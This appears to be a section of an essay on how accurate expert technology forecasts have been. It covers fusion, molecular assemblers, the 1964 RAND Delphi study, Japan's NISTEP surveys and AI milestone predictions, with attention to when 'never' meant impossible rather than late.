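Some of the delay in fusion power was due to a lack of money. A 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration projected a demonstration power plant in 1990 with the largest budget and in 2005 with a moderate one. If spending stayed at its existing level, the planners thought practical fusion power might never arrive. American spending later fell below that level. The planners believed fusion power was possible, but their forecast included "never" because it depended on what the government would pay for.

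### Molecular assemblers

The doubters have been right so far about molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build products by placing reactive molecules one at a time. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked it in *Scientific American* in September 2001, where he asked how soon such machines would appear and answered "never".

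Smalley argued that an assembler could not work because it would have to control many atoms at once in a space too small for the mechanical "fingers" it would need. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where the machine put them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom, and cited ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells, as proof that molecular assembly is possible. Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and can't make things like steel or computer chips.

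Twenty-five years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. This is consistent with assemblers being either impossible or just further off, so Smalley's case against them still depends on his chemical arguments. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council thought it was too early to predict reliably what such systems could eventually do.

### The 1964 RAND study

Famous cases are too selective a sample to show how often experts are right. A long list of forecasts written down in advance is a better test.

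Gordon and Helmer's study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, produced one of the earliest such lists. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part in six panels on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and its members saw a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. This is the Delphi method, which RAND invented. For each development, Gordon and Helmer reported the year by which it was as likely as not to have happened, and "never" was an allowed answer. Some of the forecasts were:

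| Development | Median | Middle half of answers | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980 to 2000 | Not yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987 to 2000 | Cloud seeding only |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983 to 2000 | Not yet |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985 to never | Not yet |
| Extending intelligence by linking brain and computer | 2020 | 1990 to never | Medical implants only |
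| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | 1997 to never | Not yet |

Panelists mostly answered "never" about developments that others expected to come late. Gordon and Helmer listed developments from the first five panels that might have military uses. Ten had a median forecast date before 2000, and for each of these fewer than a quarter of the panel said "never". Another ten had a later median date or a median of "never", and for eight of these at least a quarter of the panel said "never".

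Simple arithmetic would produce much of this pattern, so it supports the fourth view less than it seems to. If three people in ten say "never", the panel's median is the date by which five of the other seven expect the technology, which is later than the median of those seven. The wide ranges also suggest that panellists disagreed rather than shared a vague sense that the technology was distant. A quarter expected commercial rocket travel by 1985, and at least another quarter expected it never to happen.

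Panellists who explained why they answered "never" tended to give specific reasons. One objection to drugs that raise intelligence was that they could not change the connections between brain cells. An objection to talking with extraterrestrials was that each reply would take unbearably long. By contrast, people who expected long delays often said that a field was young or the public would resist.

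People can give a specific reason for doubting a technology and still be wrong. A minority thought that the chemical correction of hereditary defects would come late or never, because doctors would have to treat the embryo while it was out of reach in the womb. That objection applied only to treating embryos, and in 2023 regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits blood-forming cells taken from the patient.

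The panels sometimes combined their judgements of when a technology would arrive and whether it was possible. Gordon and Helmer summarised the majority view of gravity control as "not for 100 years, if ever". But most of the automation panel separated the two judgements for a universal language, which they thought would be feasible within a few decades but would never develop, because automated communication would make it less necessary.

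Clearer wording also removed most of the panel's doubt about one forecast. The question first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer changed it to ask about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and then explained that "understands" meant only being able to answer printed questions. The median answer was then 1990, and three quarters of the panel expected the machine by 2000. General systems that could answer a wide range of such questions came only in the 2020s, decades later than most of the panel expected.

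The panels were also too confident. For developments expected by 2000, the year by which members were 90% sure of arrival was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they were 50% sure. If a development had the same chance of arriving each year and was certain to arrive eventually, it would be 3.3 times as far away. If the fusion forecast followed the usual pattern, the panel was 90% confident that fusion would arrive by about 2004.

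Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, looks back at Gordon and Helmer's study for RAND and lists successes such as artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. The panels did badly on space, expecting a permanent Moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. Neither was physically impossible, but governments stopped funding such programmes. Gravity control has not arrived, and Gordon and Helmer had been surprised that the panel did not reject it outright.

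### How many forecasts come true

Bauman gives examples but no count. A count is possible for the 100 technologies that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that eight judges later rated about 45% of these forecasts as accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident, although many of the forecasts were too vague to score reliably.

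The judges could choose "not yet" as well as "just wrong", which at least separates a late technology from a bad idea. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining were among the worst-rated forecasts. The United States had already dug a large crater with a nuclear bomb in 1962, so the second forecast failed for some reason other than technical impossibility.

A smaller study, *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), also found that the forecasts in a 1969 Delphi exercise had been too optimistic. When researchers went back to the contributors, many had lost faith in the project.

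### Japan's national surveys

Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, the longest record of its kind. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs the surveys. Respondents estimate the year each "topic" will be realized, or answer that it will not be. The twelfth survey covered about 836 topics up to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to participants, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024).

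Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how expert panels scored the first five surveys. By the end of 2009, about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The words "in part" matter, as the results about twenty years after each survey show. They come from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of how often the forecasts came true:

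| Survey | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The panels could be generous in judging topics partly realized. One topic from 1992 was AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, which experts had expected to arrive in 2017. The panel counted it as partly realized by 2009.

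Yokoo found that topics with earlier predicted dates came true more often. More topics became fully realized as time passed, but the share of unrealized topics stayed at about 30%. This suggests that some of these topics will never come true, so a late predicted date did carry some information about that risk.

However, "never" here seldom means that the technology is impossible. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure, but in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, replacement by another technology contributed to about 30% of the failures. For example, experts in 1992 expected a worldwide network of digital telephone lines by 2004, but other technology made it unnecessary. This is consistent with Bostrom's completion conjecture, because people got the capability another way. Other topics failed because of cost, public opposition or lack of demand.

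Some dates kept moving away, as they did for fusion. These are the forecasts for a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body:

| Survey | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

(From 1982 on, two groups of experts considered the same topic and gave different years.)

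Experts also predicted that some technologies would arrive later than they did. When the panels scored each survey about twenty years later, 20 to 30% of the topics with dates still in the future had already come true at least partly. In the 1992 survey, this was true of 29 of the 46 life-science topics expected after 2010, but of only one or two in energy and in space. Yokoo suspects that experts assume biology takes a long time. Shortly before scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would be possible in 2015.

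These surveys could also test the fourth view. Yokoo compares the predicted dates with what happened, but not with the share of respondents who answered "will not be realized". Each survey covers hundreds of topics, so comparing the dates with that share would be far more informative than the 1964 study, as long as the median dates exclude respondents who gave that answer.

### AI milestones

AI researchers' forecasts have moved in a similar way. Alexander scored the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. By the time he wrote, soon after ChatGPT came out, six had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The 2022 survey asked different researchers about the same milestones, and nine came early and none late. The researchers had expected five of them to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT reached them within about three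 months.

Alexander suggests that researchers partly choose a number of years away that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year. The median change in forecast dates between the two surveys was three years. It would have been zero if researchers had kept to the same dates, and six years if they had kept to the same number of years away. He suggests that people say "thirty years" to signal that something is hard but not impossible. If so, a distant date can express belief that a technology is possible, whereas on the fourth view it is a sign of doubt.

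In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals was 2066. In 2022, the median was 2037. AI reached that level in 2026.

In October 2026 Todd scored eighteen months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by then.

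The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

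An arrival in 2026 is consistent with the LEAP panel's median forecast of a 60% chance by 2040, but it is surprising given the panel's forecast of only 10% by 2027. Events with a 10% chance do happen, but the panel also underestimated AI's scores in mathematics and the length of the tasks it could do. These misses are not independent, since they all reflect the same rapid progress, but together they suggest that the panel underestimated the pace of progress.

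### Wrong about the date or about what is possible

The typical expert on the panel seems to have been wrong mainly about the date. The panel's median forecasts were 10% by the end of 2027 and 60% by 2040. If the yearly chance had stayed constant from the survey in autumn 2025, the 10% forecast would imply only about 50% by 2040. An expert who seriously doubted that AI could ever do it should have given a forecast that levelled off. This is not conclusive, because each median may come from a different person.

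The experts' answers also varied widely around the median. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave less than a 30% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave more than 81%. A low answer could mean "late" or "never", and only the experts who meant "never" would have been wrong about whether the technology was possible.

Panellists who said that AI would first need entirely new architectures made the same kind of claim as Newcomb, who thought that flight would need a new metal or force. The date a technology arrives isn't enough to show whether such a claim was right. The Wrights flew without a new metal, but atomic power did need a reaction that Rutherford had not described.

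Public arguments can be even harder to classify. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Someone who uses that phrase might mean that AI can't do original mathematics, or only that it won't do so soon.

AI researchers have also made the opposite error of predicting advances too early. In 1958 the researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that a machine could do it, but a computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, almost thirty years after their deadline.
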